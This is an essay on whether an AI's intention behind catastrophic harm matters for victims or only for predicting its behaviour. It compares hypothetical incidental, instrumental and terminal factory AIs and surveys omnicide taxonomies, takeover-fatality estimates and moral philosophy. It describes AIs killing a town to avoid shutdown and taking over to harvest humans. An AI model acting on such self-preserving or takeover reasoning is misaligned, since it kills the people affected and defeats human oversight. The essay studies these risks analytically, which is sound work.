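# Whether the Intention Behind AI Harm Matters for Victims or Only for Prediction

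## The question and three kinds of AI harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm because it aims to, or as a side effect of doing something else. Ethics and criminal law both treat that difference as important when a human does the harm. Whether it is also important for AI is less clear, especially in a catastrophe where an AI system kills a great many people, or everyone. The victims die in either case, but a system that aimed to kill them may behave differently afterwards from one that didn't, so anyone trying to prevent the next catastrophe would want to know which it was.

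### Three systems and one town

In three hypothetical scenarios, a different AI system runs a factory beside the same town. Each system picks the plan with the higher expected score, and if two plans tie, it picks the one that doesn't kill anyone. All three systems kill everyone in the town.

The incidental AI can run its factory using a dirty method, which yields 100 units of output but kills the townspeople with pollution, or a clean method, which yields 99. Nobody is threatening to shut the system down, and its score gives no weight to the townspeople's lives, so it chooses the dirty method for the extra unit.

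The instrumental AI can also make 100 units, but there is a 30% chance that the town shuts it down first, in which case it makes none. If it spares the town, its expected output is 0.7 × 100 = 70 units. If it kills the town, it removes that risk and makes 100.

The terminal AI makes 100 units whether it kills the town or spares it. It also values the town's death at 30 units, so killing the town scores 130 and sparing it scores 100.

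| System | Score if it kills | Score if it spares | Gain from killing | Where the gain comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental AI | 100 | 99 | 1 | a slightly more productive method |
| Instrumental AI | 100 | 70 | 30 | no more risk of shutdown |
| Terminal AI | 130 | 100 | 30 | the deaths themselves |

The instrumental and terminal AIs both gain 30 units, but from different sources. Terminal harm is harm an agent wants for its own sake. Instrumental harm is harm an agent brings about as a means to something else it wants. Incidental harm is a side effect of an agent's actions that serves none of its ends, whether or not the agent foresaw it. A harm's intention structure is its place in the agent's plan, as an end, a means or a side effect.

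One way to check which kind a harm is: let the plan go ahead, and suppose that by some fluke everyone in the town survives unhurt. The incidental AI has lost nothing and still has its 100 units. The instrumental AI is back to facing a 30% chance of shutdown, and the terminal AI is missing the 30 units it wanted from the deaths. Now suppose the town survives but loses any means of shutting the factory down. That suits the instrumental AI perfectly well, while the terminal AI is still 30 units short. (A harm can also be both end and means. A system that faced the shutdown risk and valued the deaths at 30 would gain 60 units by killing.)

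The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham drew this distinction in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), using the death of King William II, whom Sir Walter Tyrrel shot on a stag hunt. If Tyrrel killed the king out of hatred, for the pleasure of it, Bentham called the death "ultimately" intentional. If Tyrrel wanted to rob the body, it was "mediately" intentional. If he was aiming at the stag, saw that he was as likely to hit the king as the stag, and shot anyway, it was "obliquely" intentional. Bentham counted the death as unintentional only if Tyrrel never thought of it or saw no danger of it.

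Incidental harm includes both Tyrrel aiming at the stag and Tyrrel never thinking of the king. The incidental AI may have predicted the deaths and gone ahead because they did not lower its score, which makes them a foreseen side effect. Or it may never have connected its smoke with the town, which makes them an unforeseen accident. With the payoffs above, its choice is the same in both cases. But suppose it had put a value of 5 units on the town's survival. With foresight it would have chosen the clean plan, since the dirty one would now score only 95. Without foresight it would have polluted anyway. So we can infer that the system valued the town at less than one unit if it foresaw the deaths, but not if they were an accident.

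### What "intention" means for a machine

Words like "wants" and "values" are shorthand here for how a system ranks outcomes. "Intention" means the role that a harm has in a system's plan, so a system with no conscious experiences could have intentions as long as it picks between plans because of what they lead to. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) take a similar approach in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They define the intention behind an agent's act in terms of its reasons for choosing that act, formalise the definition in a type of causal model, and show how to infer the intentions of language models and other AI systems from behaviour. They also concede that ascribing intent to AI is contentious and that no theory of intention for AI agents is universally accepted.

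Ordinary usage is a poor guide to what counts as intentional, because people are readier to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with a runaway trolley. One person diverts it onto one worker to save five others, and another does so to spare a rare wildflower. The worker's death does nothing for either plan, so both people only foresaw it. If it is tempting to say that the second person intended the death, that is because we disapprove of the choice.

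The plan-based definition is also unclear in some cases. It can be hard to say whether the instrumental AI needs the townspeople dead or only unable to reach the off switch. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution has emerged. The town example counts as instrumental because the AI removes the risk by killing the townspeople.

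Most crimes require a *mens rea* (Latin for "guilty mind"), a particular mental state in the accused. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, defines four such states. A person acts purposely when his or her conscious object is to cause the result, and knowingly when aware that the result is practically certain. A person acts recklessly by consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave, and negligently by failing to perceive such a risk when he or she should have, in a gross departure from reasonable care. Because purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what the person was conscious of, these definitions can't be applied unchanged to a notion of intention that assumes no consciousness.

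### How existing classifications sort by intent

Some researchers already classify AI risks by intent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans ("omnicide"). Its decision tree first separates unintentional omnicides from those with an intent to kill behind them, then divides the intentional ones by who held that intent: a state, an institution such as a company, a smaller group of individuals, or an AI system itself. A scenario that fits several of the five categories goes into the earliest one.

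In their example of unintentional omnicide, robots take over production and politics, solar panels become more profitable than crops, pollution that is toxic to people but harmless to machines rises, and most of the remaining humans starve. Machines also kill some violent protesters, but those killings aren't the main cause of extinction. In their story of intentional omnicide by AI, a ruling group of AI systems no longer needs human workers and harvests people, along with the rest of the biosphere, for building materials and fuel. The systems have no evident grudge, so the harm is instrumental by the definitions above. The tree still groups it with an attack by terrorists who want humanity gone, because the tree separates intended from unintended killing but doesn't distinguish killing as an end from killing as a means.

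Critch and Tsimerman call the killing of nearly everyone intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. They borrow the reasoning from transferred intent, a doctrine in homicide law under which a killer's intent towards one victim can extend to others who die from the same act. In their story about states, automated drone fleets respond to each border violation with a deeper one until a world war has killed almost all humans. No government sets out to end humanity, but the attacks are deliberate, so the omnicide counts as intentional.

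That rule works better for assigning responsibility than for forecasting. Suppose an AI released a gas to kill the one operator who could switch it off, and the gas killed the whole town. Critch and Tsimerman would class every death as intentional. But only the operator's death was instrumental to the AI's plan, and the others were incidental. This second description is more useful for predicting what the system would do in a town with no operator.

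Classifications also define "intentional" differently. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 documents and coded a risk as intentional if it was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. It coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, with intent unclear in the rest. Under this definition, as under Bentham's, an incidental AI that foresaw the town's deaths killed intentionally. Under Critch and Tsimerman's definition it killed unintentionally, and the *Model Penal Code* supports their usage, since it equates "intentionally" with "purposely".

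*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, instead classifies harms by what the AI system knew. It calls a harm misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system didn't know its outputs would lead to it. The polluting factory could be either, depending on what the system foresaw. The paper separates the two because they need different remedies. Testing and other ordinary safety engineering can greatly reduce mistakes, whereas a misaligned system requires defences against an adversary.

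These authors all sort harms by intent to help prevent them, not because intended deaths are worse. Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had made this explicit in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks organised by whose actions led to the harm and whether those actions were deliberate. They point out that sorting disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also cover every case, but would help nobody. They count a taxonomy as useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions.

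Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives rough guesses about which kind of harm is most likely, and warns that they are speculative and low-effort. If misaligned AI systems took over, it estimates a 15% chance of human extinction from industrial expansion, with people dying mostly as a by-product. If industrial expansion didn't cause extinction, there would be about a 5% chance of extinction from killings that help the systems take or keep power. Systems that actively want people dead contribute about 4%. These roughly match incidental, instrumental and terminal harm, but dismantling the biosphere for materials counts as industrial expansion, and it looks instrumental if people are part of the material. Still, on these guesses, most of the extinction risk comes from systems that don't want people dead as an end in itself.

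### Four things "intention matters" can mean

Giffin and Lombrozo, in *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, describe two people who start identical fires in their backyards. Annette means hers to spread and burn down her neighbour's house. Blane only wants to burn some brush. In both cases the neighbour's house catches fire. Under California law Annette could face three to eight years for arson, while Blane could face at most six years and might get away with a fine. Most people would agree that intention matters here, but they could mean any of four things by it:

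1. The outcome is worse when somebody intended it.
2. Intended harm does the victim a greater wrong.
3. The agent is more to blame.
4. The agent's future conduct is easier to predict.

The first claim is hard to believe about the fires, since one house is lost either way. The other claims are more plausible, but one can be true without another. Lightning could burn the house down without wronging anybody. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a doctor who gives a dying patient the only drug that will stop the pain, knowing it will also kill. The patient wants the drug, and the doctor dislikes the patient and relishes the thought of the death. That is a serious moral fault in the doctor, but it doesn't follow that giving the drug was wrong, or that the patient should have had to wait for a kinder doctor.

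Prediction is a separate issue. Lillehammer explains in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (2010) that Scanlon thinks intentions have "predictive significance". If someone breaks a promise in order to hurt you, their intention helps you predict what the act will probably lead to and gives you reason to worry about what they will do later. Annette's neighbour might reasonably move house for that reason. The criminal law also uses intent to judge both danger and blame.

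Some of these claims assume more about AI than others do. Blaming a machine may make no sense, and a machine may be no more able to wrong someone than lightning is. Even so, people can compare the outcomes and try to predict what the system will do next.

### The two views

The equal-badness view holds that two extinctions with the same deaths, suffering and losses are equally bad, whatever anyone intended. The view has opponents and complications, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres has written at length about how far the badness of human extinction depends on how it comes about. Under the equal-badness view, intention can still change an outcome. If the terminal AI had wanted the townspeople to die slowly, they would have suffered more, and the outcome would be worse because of the extra suffering, with nothing added for the intention itself.

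The prediction-only view is the stronger claim that intention matters only as evidence of what an agent will do. It implies that the terminal AI wronged its victims no more than the polluting AI wronged its own, and that the terminal AI's aim is no independent reason to blame it more. Someone can accept equal badness and reject the prediction-only view, for example by thinking that the terminal AI's victims suffered a graver wrong but no greater loss. But anyone who accepts the prediction-only view must also accept equal badness, because if intention matters only for prediction, it can't make the deaths worse.

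## Whether extinction is equally bad however it is caused

The argument for the equal-badness view is short:

1. How bad an outcome is depends on what happens to people and on what is lost.
2. What an agent intended doesn't, by itself, change what happens to people or what is lost.
3. So an intended extinction and an incidental one are equally bad, provided that the deaths, suffering and losses are the same.

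The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The first premise is open to question because being murdered may itself be one of the things that can happen to a person. The second is true only because it includes the words "by itself", since in practice an agent's aims can greatly affect how many people die and how they die.

### What is bad about extinction

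Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for an AI to kill all of humanity, if only because people would suffer and die early. They disagree about whether it would be bad for any other reason. Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes Going Extinct, the process in which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. This is roughly the difference between dying and being dead, and a person can dread the first without minding the second. Torres uses the distinction to sort views about extinction into three groups.

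On equivalence views, all the badness lies in Going Extinct. If machines slaughtered eight billion people, that would be the worst catastrophe possible, simply because no other catastrophe could kill more. But if everyone freely decided not to have children, and the last people died of old age, nothing bad would have happened. A sudden, painless end that nobody saw coming is a harder case. Equivalence theorists disagree about it, depending on whether they think death harms the person who dies. (Epicurus thought it didn't.)

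Further-loss views count all of that and add the badness of Being Extinct. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He argued that the difference in badness between the two wars is much greater than that between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys everything that might have come later. In 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people were still to come if humanity lasted another ten million years at a constant population, with lives of about 100 years. Other further-loss theorists care more about art, science or unfinished projects. All further-loss theorists can think extinction very bad even if everybody agrees to it, and the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

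Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humans no longer existed, because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Hardly any of them want people to be killed to bring this about. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction" and accepts only the second, which people would bring about by not having children.

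The agent's intention doesn't appear in any of these accounts. In one of Torres's scenarios, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) kills everyone within a week and then uses the atoms of their bodies for its final goals. Torres doesn't specify those goals, and all three groups can judge the outcome without knowing them. Equivalence theorists, at least, do care whether the people who died out had agreed to it. Suppose a superintelligence wanted humanity gone and persuaded everyone, with honest arguments, to stop having children. That extinction would be intended, but on an equivalence view there would be nothing bad about it. If a factory AI poisoned the whole planet as a side effect, the extinction would be a catastrophe on the same view, even though the AI wanted nobody dead.

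An AI's goals can still affect how much is lost. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to cover any descendants of ours with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On that definition, an AI that killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation might not have caused human extinction. A further-loss theorist could think much less was lost than if the AI had covered the planet in factories. This is consistent with the equal-badness view, which only covers extinctions with the same losses.

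### Whether a murder is worse than a death

The first premise depends on what belongs in an outcome. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) distinguishes an act's narrow outcome, which consists of its downstream effects, or "what happens minus the fact that the agent made it happen," from its broad outcome, which also includes the act itself. A killer's aim can't make the narrow outcome any worse, because the aim isn't an effect of the killing. But if we mean broad outcomes, a world with a billion murders might be worse than one with a billion fatal accidents.

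The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended something like the broad notion in "Rights and Agency" (1982). He proposed that we judge how good a state of affairs is by whether people's rights are fulfilled or violated, as well as by how well off people are. In one of his examples, a racist gang plans to beat up a shopkeeper called Ali. Ali's friend Donna can warn him only if she breaks into another man's room to find out where Ali has gone. Adding up everyone's pleasure and pain might not justify the break-in if the gang is large and enjoys the beating enough. Counting Ali's right not to be beaten gives Donna a much better reason to break in.

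Thomson likewise allows that it may matter a great deal morally whether a person dies of natural causes or is killed by someone else. If rights violations make outcomes worse, then extinction is worse when a killer causes it than when an asteroid causes the same deaths.

But this doesn't yet show that intention matters. A factory owner who knowingly poisons a town violates the townspeople's rights even if he would be delighted for them all to survive. So on Sen's approach, a terminal AI and an incidental AI that foresaw the deaths could both have violated eight billion people's rights, and the outcomes could still be equally bad. Anyone who thinks the terminal AI's outcome is worse would have to add that a violation is worse when the violator aims at it, which is a claim about the victim's complaint and needs its own defence. They would also have to show that a machine can violate rights,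 because if it can't, the AI catastrophe is no worse on this approach than the asteroid.

Counting wrongs as part of an outcome also has an awkward result, which Muñoz illustrates with the Footbridge case. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and the only way to save them is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Pushing him seems wrong, which is a problem for consequentialists, who think that only the goodness or badness of an act's outcome can make it right or wrong. Some of them reply that the killing is itself a very bad part of the outcome. But pushing leaves one person dead instead of five, so for its outcome to be worse, the fact that somebody killed the man has to be worse than four extra deaths. Muñoz sees some merit in the familiar objection that it doesn't seem to be.

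His own objection is that the reply undermines the reason for being a consequentialist. Consequentialism is attractive if acting is just producing outcomes. But if two acts with the same effects can differ in value because only one is a killing, then an act is more than what it produces, and it is no longer obvious why the outcome should determine whether the act is right.

Non-consequentialists don't need the reply. They can object that pushing the man violates his rights without changing how they rank the outcomes. So even if murder is much worse conduct than causing an accident, it doesn't follow that a murder is a worse outcome than an accidental death.

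### Rescue from a murder or from an accident

A better test leaves out the killer's choice. Ruth and Colin are drowning at opposite ends of a lake, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. Ruth was pushed in by a man who wanted to kill her, while Colin slipped. They are the same age, equally frightened and equally loved. The man who pushed Ruth has since died of a heart attack, so nobody is left to punish or deter. Should the rescuer prefer to save Ruth?

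If the two deaths would be equally bad, the rescuer might as well toss a coin. Colin would lose just as much by drowning as Ruth would, and it would be odd to tell him that his death matters less because nobody wanted it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare on the philosopher Thomas Nagel support this answer. In Nagel's example, you need to get your friends to hospital after a car accident, and twisting a child's arm would help you do it. You have a strong reason not to twist it. But if you had to choose between helping your friends and preventing an arm-twisting, you should clearly help your friends. So the strength of your reason can't come from how bad arm-twistings are from everyone's point of view.

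Mogensen (2015), in *Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?*, defends a similar position using "optimific" wrongs, which are wrong acts that have the best available outcome. Killing one person to save five might be an example. Suppose you could stop someone who is about to do this. If you stand back, you only allow a harm, and five people live instead of one. Mogensen finds a plausible argument that you may stand back. To resist it, you would need a principle that there is always some reason to prevent a wrong act beyond the harm to its victims. The rescuer would need the same extra reason to prefer Ruth, and Mogensen thinks it would be a mistake to value preventing wrong acts in this way.

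The case for saving Ruth starts from what bystanders ought to want. In *Agent-neutral deontology*, Dougherty (2011) imagines that the mafia will kill two strangers unless you kill a third. Deontologists, who think some kinds of act are wrong even when they have the best results, can tell you not to kill. Dougherty argues that they can also expect a bystander to oppose your killing the third stranger and to stop you if possible, so their objection isn't just about you avoiding wrongdoing yourself. Dougherty also sets out a matching way to rank outcomes, on which one killing that prevents two others is worse than the two would have been. Dougherty doesn't think this ranking is correct, but doesn't think it's crazy either.

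*Solving the Problem of Optimific Wrongs by Reinterpreting Non-Consequentialist Duties* (2025) describes a case in which you could prevent an optimific killing, one that leads to the best outcome, just by letting the killer see you. Intuitively, you should. This is hard to explain because preventing the killing makes the outcome worse, and standing back isn't itself a killing. An intermediate position is that bystanders don't generally do wrong by failing to prevent such killings, but in some cases it is wrong to stand back if their reason is that more people will live.

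These cases are only indirect evidence about Ruth and Colin, because they all involve a killing that saves other people. Someone could think that such killings are especially bad but that an ordinary murder is about as bad as an accidental death. The philosopher Kieran Setiya's view seems to imply roughly this.

Giving priority to murder victims is harder to defend when saving them means letting more people die. Suppose a murder is 5% worse than an accidental death. Then 100 murders are as bad as 105 accidental deaths, so a rescuer who can prevent either 100 murders or 104 accidental deaths should prevent the murders, even though four more people will die. If the difference were larger than 5%, the rescuer would have to let even more people die. Using the difference only to break ties avoids this problem, but then it hardly matters when the numbers of deaths are unequal.

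With a 5% premium, the murder of all eight billion people would be as bad as 8.4 billion accidental deaths. On an equivalence view, cutting the risk of an incidental extinction by 1.05 percentage points would then be worth as much as cutting the risk of a murderous one by 1 point. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people count as much as the people alive now, the premium is less than a millionth of the total. So if wrongs count toward how bad an outcome is, the equal-badness view may be false, but the difference is probably too small to change anyone's priorities.

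### When the outcomes are not the same

The second premise is about cases in which only the intention differs, but agents with different intentions would usually do different things. An AI that wanted everyone dead would search bunkers and submarines for survivors. An indifferent AI would have no such motive, and might leave people alive wherever its pollution didn't reach, or even have reasons to spare them. An AI that wanted people to suffer would have a reason to keep them alive for as long as possible.

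How much people suffer also depends on what they believe. Torres argues that extinction-causing catastrophes differ from others in kind, not just in degree. In an ordinary disaster, people can comfort each other by saying it isn't the end of the world, but in an extinction that would be false. People who thought an AI was hunting them might suffer even more. But that extra suffering would come from their belief about the AI's intention, and would be just as bad if the belief were mistaken.

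Some researchers study s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, reserves the term for suffering that would exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude, and divides the risks according to how the suffering comes about:

- Incidental s-risks come from agents that are after something else, and either don't care about the suffering or won't pay the cost of avoiding it. Baumann compares them to factory farming, where animals suffer because that is the cheapest way to produce meat, and nobody has to hate them. A future AI might run vast numbers of simulated minds, capable of suffering, to learn about human psychology.
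- Agential s-risks come from agents that actively want to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge.
- Natural s-risks have no powerful agent behind them. Wild animals might turn out to suffer on a great many planets, for instance.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses the same three categories, and lists AIs that deliberately create suffering as an agential risk.

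Baumann's categories do not match the distinction between terminal, instrumental and incidental harm. He classes painful experiments as incidental s-risks, although he describes the suffering as instrumental for gaining information. He classes a threat to cause terrible suffering unless an enemy gives in as an agential s-risk, even though the side making the threat may only want to win. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, divides the categories differently, counting some harm from indifference to other groups as agential.

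The typology shows that an indifferent AI could also cause enormous suffering. Such an AI would presumably switch to a painless method if that took fewer resources, whereas an AI that wanted suffering would keep looking for ways to produce more.

### Badness before and after the fact

Before anyone knows what an AI will do, we can only compare expected badness, which is the sum of each possible outcome's badness multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that on an equivalence view a quick extinction has a badness of 100, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people has a badness of 99, and prolonged suffering followed by extinction has a badness of 1,000. On a further-loss view, any outcome with no survivors is worse by 900.

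| What the AI wants | Quick extinction | 1% survive | Long suffering, then extinction | Expected badness (equivalence view) | Expected badness (further-loss view) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Something unrelated to people | 60% | 40% | 0% | 99.6 | 639.6 |
| Everyone dead | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| People to suffer | 90% | 0% | 10% | 190 | 1,090 |

On the equivalence view, the first two AIs are almost equally bad, since a few survivors only make the death toll slightly smaller. On the further-loss view, the second AI is much worse because it kills everyone, leaving no survivors who might rebuild. A pro-extinctionist would count Being Extinct in the outcome's favor, and so could rank the AI that kills everyone as less bad than the one that leaves survivors.

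The third AI's expected badness depends heavily on the probability of prolonged suffering, which nobody knows. 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are much less likely than extinction. If the probability were 0.1% rather than 10%, the third AI would score only 100.9 on the equivalence view. But s-risks by definition involve suffering on an astronomical scale, so 1,000 may be far too low a score for that suffering. At 100,000, even a 0.1% chance brings the AI's expected badness back up to 199.9.

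This also affects what people should do to prevent a catastrophe. Knutsson (2025) warns in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* that measures to reduce one of these risks may increase another. For instance, stopping an AI from killing everyone could make things worse if people then lived under an AI that wanted them to suffer.

All of these differences exist only before the outcome occurs. If each of the three AIs does kill everyone quickly, the outcome scores 100 in all three cases on the equivalence view and 1,000 in all three on the further-loss view. The third AI has failed to cause the suffering it wanted.

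## Whether being harmed on purpose wrongs the victim more

Two victims can suffer the same loss and still have different complaints. Early English law ignored this difference. Giffin and Lombrozo explain that it aimed to compensate victims quickly, before they or their families started a blood feud. If a man killed his neighbour's sheep, he owed a sheep, whether he had done it by accident or out of spite. A new sheep makes up for the loss. But if the man acted out of spite, the neighbour may also keep worrying about it, and may feel wronged in a way that a new sheep doesn't put right.

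A victim can therefore complain about three things:

- a loss of welfare, such as pain, injury or the years of life that death takes away
- the experience of being a target, such as fear or humiliation
- the wrong itself, meaning that somebody treated the victim in a way they had a claim against

Suffering a loss, being wronged, and feeling targeted don't always occur together. If a man poisons his aunt in her sleep for her money, she loses her life and is wronged, but never feels targeted. A soldier who thinks a stray bullet was meant for him feels targeted, although nobody aimed at him. If an assassin's rifle jams and the target never finds out, the target has lost nothing and felt nothing, but many people would still say that the assassin wronged them.

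Losses and bad experiences already count towards how bad an outcome is, so the prediction-only view is mainly threatened by the wrong.

### Whether malice makes pain worse

In *The Sting of Intentional Pain*, Gray and Wegner (2008) gave electric shocks to volunteers and analysed the results for 43 of them. Each participant believed that a partner in another room was choosing which of two tasks they would do, judging the pitch of tones or rating the discomfort of a shock. The partner was working for the researchers. In one group, the partner chose the shock. In the other, the partner chose the tones, but the participants knew that the experiment switched the tasks without the partner's knowledge. Both groups knew a shock was coming, so surprise can't explain the results.

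The researchers had set the voltage for each participant at a level that person found very uncomfortable. On a seven-point scale of discomfort, the intended shocks averaged 3.62 and the unintended ones 3.00. The two groups had given similar ratings in the practice rounds. Participants also got used to the unintended shocks but not to the intended ones.

This was a small study, and later results are mixed. *The Power of Good Intentions* (Gray, 2012) reported a similar experiment with 72 people. Pain ratings averaged 4.48 for malicious shocks and 4.23 for unintended ones. In a third group, participants learned that their partner believed each shock would earn the participant a lottery ticket. These shocks averaged only 3.95, although the partner had chosen them deliberately. Participants' belief that their partner had their interests at heart predicted how much the shocks hurt, but their belief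 that the partner meant to shock them did not. So if a partner's state of mind does affect pain, malice or kindness seems to matter rather than intention as such.

Other researchers varied how many shocks the partner could have chosen. *Feeling More Pain, Yet Showing Less* (Peeters and Vlaeyen, 2011) found that a more threatening partner increased reported pain specifically among people who tend to think catastrophically about pain. *The influence of social threat on pain, aggression and empathy* (Karos and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on pain intensity among 71 women, although those who thought their partner had chosen to hurt them were more aggressive afterwards. *Hide your Pain* (Karos, Meulders and colleagues), a later experiment with 32 women, did find a difference. Pain averaged 6.18 out of 10 when the partner gave the most shocks allowed and 5.71 when the partner gave the fewest,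 though both partners gave the same number. But the first partner also acted coldly and the second showed concern, so the choice itself may not explain the whole difference.

*Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015) tested something closer to ordinary selfishness. Two people had to share 24 shocks. When one of them chose to take 18, the other rated the remaining six as less painful than six shocks assigned by chance. But when the first person took only six, the other rated the remaining 18 as no more painful than 18 assigned by chance. The researchers suggest that pain ratings may already have levelled off by 18 shocks. Another possibility is that selfishness doesn't make pain worse the way malice does. Only 25 people received the shocks, too few to settle which explanation is right.

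If a selfish motive doesn't make harm more painful, only the terminal AI's motive would add to its victims' pain. In the experiments that found an effect of malice, the partner had no apparent reason to give a shock except to hurt someone, whereas the incidental and instrumental AIs have other reasons for what they do. Even the terminal AI's motive would add pain only if the townspeople knew or suspected what it wanted. The added pain would also be small compared with the loss of a life, since the experiments found differences of well under one point on a discomfort scale.

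### How observers judge the damage

The psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske studied observers rather than victims in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013). Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes one of their experiments, in which 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut his employees' pay. Those told he did it on purpose rated the harm to the employees 39% higher than those told it was an accident.

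In the other experiment, 55 people read about a water shortage, briefly saw an itemised list of the damage, and estimated the total. The true figure was $2,862. People who thought a man had deliberately diverted the river guessed $5,120 on average, 79% too high, while the comparison group guessed $2,753. The exaggeration persisted even when the researchers offered money for accurate answers. According to Scientific American, the comparison group read about an accidental diversion, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* describes a drought. If it was a drought, the difference might come from having somebody to blame rather than from intention.

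Observers may also exaggerate how much a victim can feel. Scientific American describes separate experiments about Ann, a patient in a persistent vegetative state. When people read that a nurse had cut off Ann's food supply on purpose, they thought Ann had more mental capacity than when they read that it was an accident. In other versions, Ann was a robot or a corpse, and people still attributed more awareness to her if someone had mistreated her.

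Not every study finds this pattern. In *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments*, observers rated the pain of accident victims slightly higher than that of victims of deliberate harm (6.38 versus 6.16).

Ames and Fiske, in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms*, investigate whether people exaggerate deliberate harm because they want to blame someone. If so, the error could reinforce itself. Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review evidence that people blame the same reckless act more when its consequences are worse. An observer who overestimates the damage because it was deliberate might use that estimate to justify still more blame. So the impression that the terminal AI's victims suffered more than the polluting AI's is weak evidence that they did.

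### The trodden hand and the kicked dog

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson imagines someone treading on his hand. It may hurt just as much if the person did it accidentally while trying to help him as if they did it out of malice or contempt. But Strawson would resent the malice or contempt in a way that he wouldn't resent the accident. He argues that we care a great deal about other people's attitudes towards us, as well as about what they do to us.

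Strawson's example of the trodden hand, often used to show that intention matters, distinguishes both the terminal AI and the incidental one from someone who causes an innocent accident, but not from each other. Strawson groups contemptuous disregard with the wish to injure. If a factory owner knows that his smoke will kill the townspeople and doesn't care, they can resent him even though he doesn't want them dead.

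The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes similarly wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked." Holmes was discussing revenge, which he thought was the origin of legal liability. He argued that people seek revenge mainly for deliberate harm because revenge presupposes blame.

But a dog might treat a kick differently only because someone who has kicked it may do so again. It could learn to avoid that person without having any idea that it had been wronged. The remark therefore fits the prediction-only view at least as well as the view that deliberate harm is a greater wrong. Human resentment is harder to explain this way, because we can resent a dead man for something he did years ago, even though he can't do it again.

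### Aiming at harm and using people

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel uses the case of someone twisting a child's arm to explain what is distinctive about deliberate harm. The twister has to let the child's pain guide them, twisting harder if the first twist doesn't hurt enough. Nagel thinks this is the reverse of how we should act, because we should steer away from pain. He adds that the victim can object to someone aiming at their pain, and not only to how much it hurts.

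By this standard, the instrumental and terminal AIs both wrong their victims in a way that the incidental AI doesn't. The instrumental AI would have a reason to use more poison if the first dose left enough people alive to shut down the factory, and the terminal AI would have one if anyone survived. The incidental AI would have no such reason. But an agent that aims at harm is also more dangerous because it would do more to make sure the harm happens, so our reaction to Nagel's example could be partly a reaction to the danger.

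Warren Quinn offers a different explanation in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (1989). If an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and this harms them, Quinn thinks the agent is treating them as though they existed for that purpose. He thinks people have a strong claim against this, though it can be outweighed. Someone who harms people as a side effect may give their lives far too little weight, but doesn't assign them a role in a plan.

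Quinn's account also helps with the problem of closeness, because the agent only has to intend the victims' involvement that leads to their death or injury, not the death or injury itself. Even if the instrumental AI doesn't need the townspeople dead, it does something to them because that serves its plan.

Quinn then separates agents who remove people as obstacles from agents who exploit their presence. He thinks exploitation is harder to justify. We can tell the two apart by asking how each AI would do if the town had never existed. The instrumental AI would still make 100 units, because nobody would be there to shut it down, so it removes the townspeople as an obstacle. The terminal AI would score 100 rather than 130, because there would be nobody to kill, so it gains from their presence. An AI that harvested people for building materials would also gain from their presence, even if it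 had no wish for them to die.

Supposing for now that a machine can wrong people at all, the three accounts apply to the AIs as follows:

| AI system | Strawson: ill will or disregard? | Nagel: does harm guide its actions? | Quinn: does it use people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental, deaths unforeseen | No | No | No |
| Incidental, deaths foreseen | Yes, disregard | No | No |
| Instrumental | Yes, disregard | Yes | Yes, by removing them |
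| Terminal | Yes, ill will | Yes | Yes, by exploiting their presence |

Only Quinn's account gives a reason to think the terminal AI does a greater wrong than the instrumental AI. The reason is that the terminal AI gains from having victims, but so does the AI that harvests them.

### The claim not to be killed

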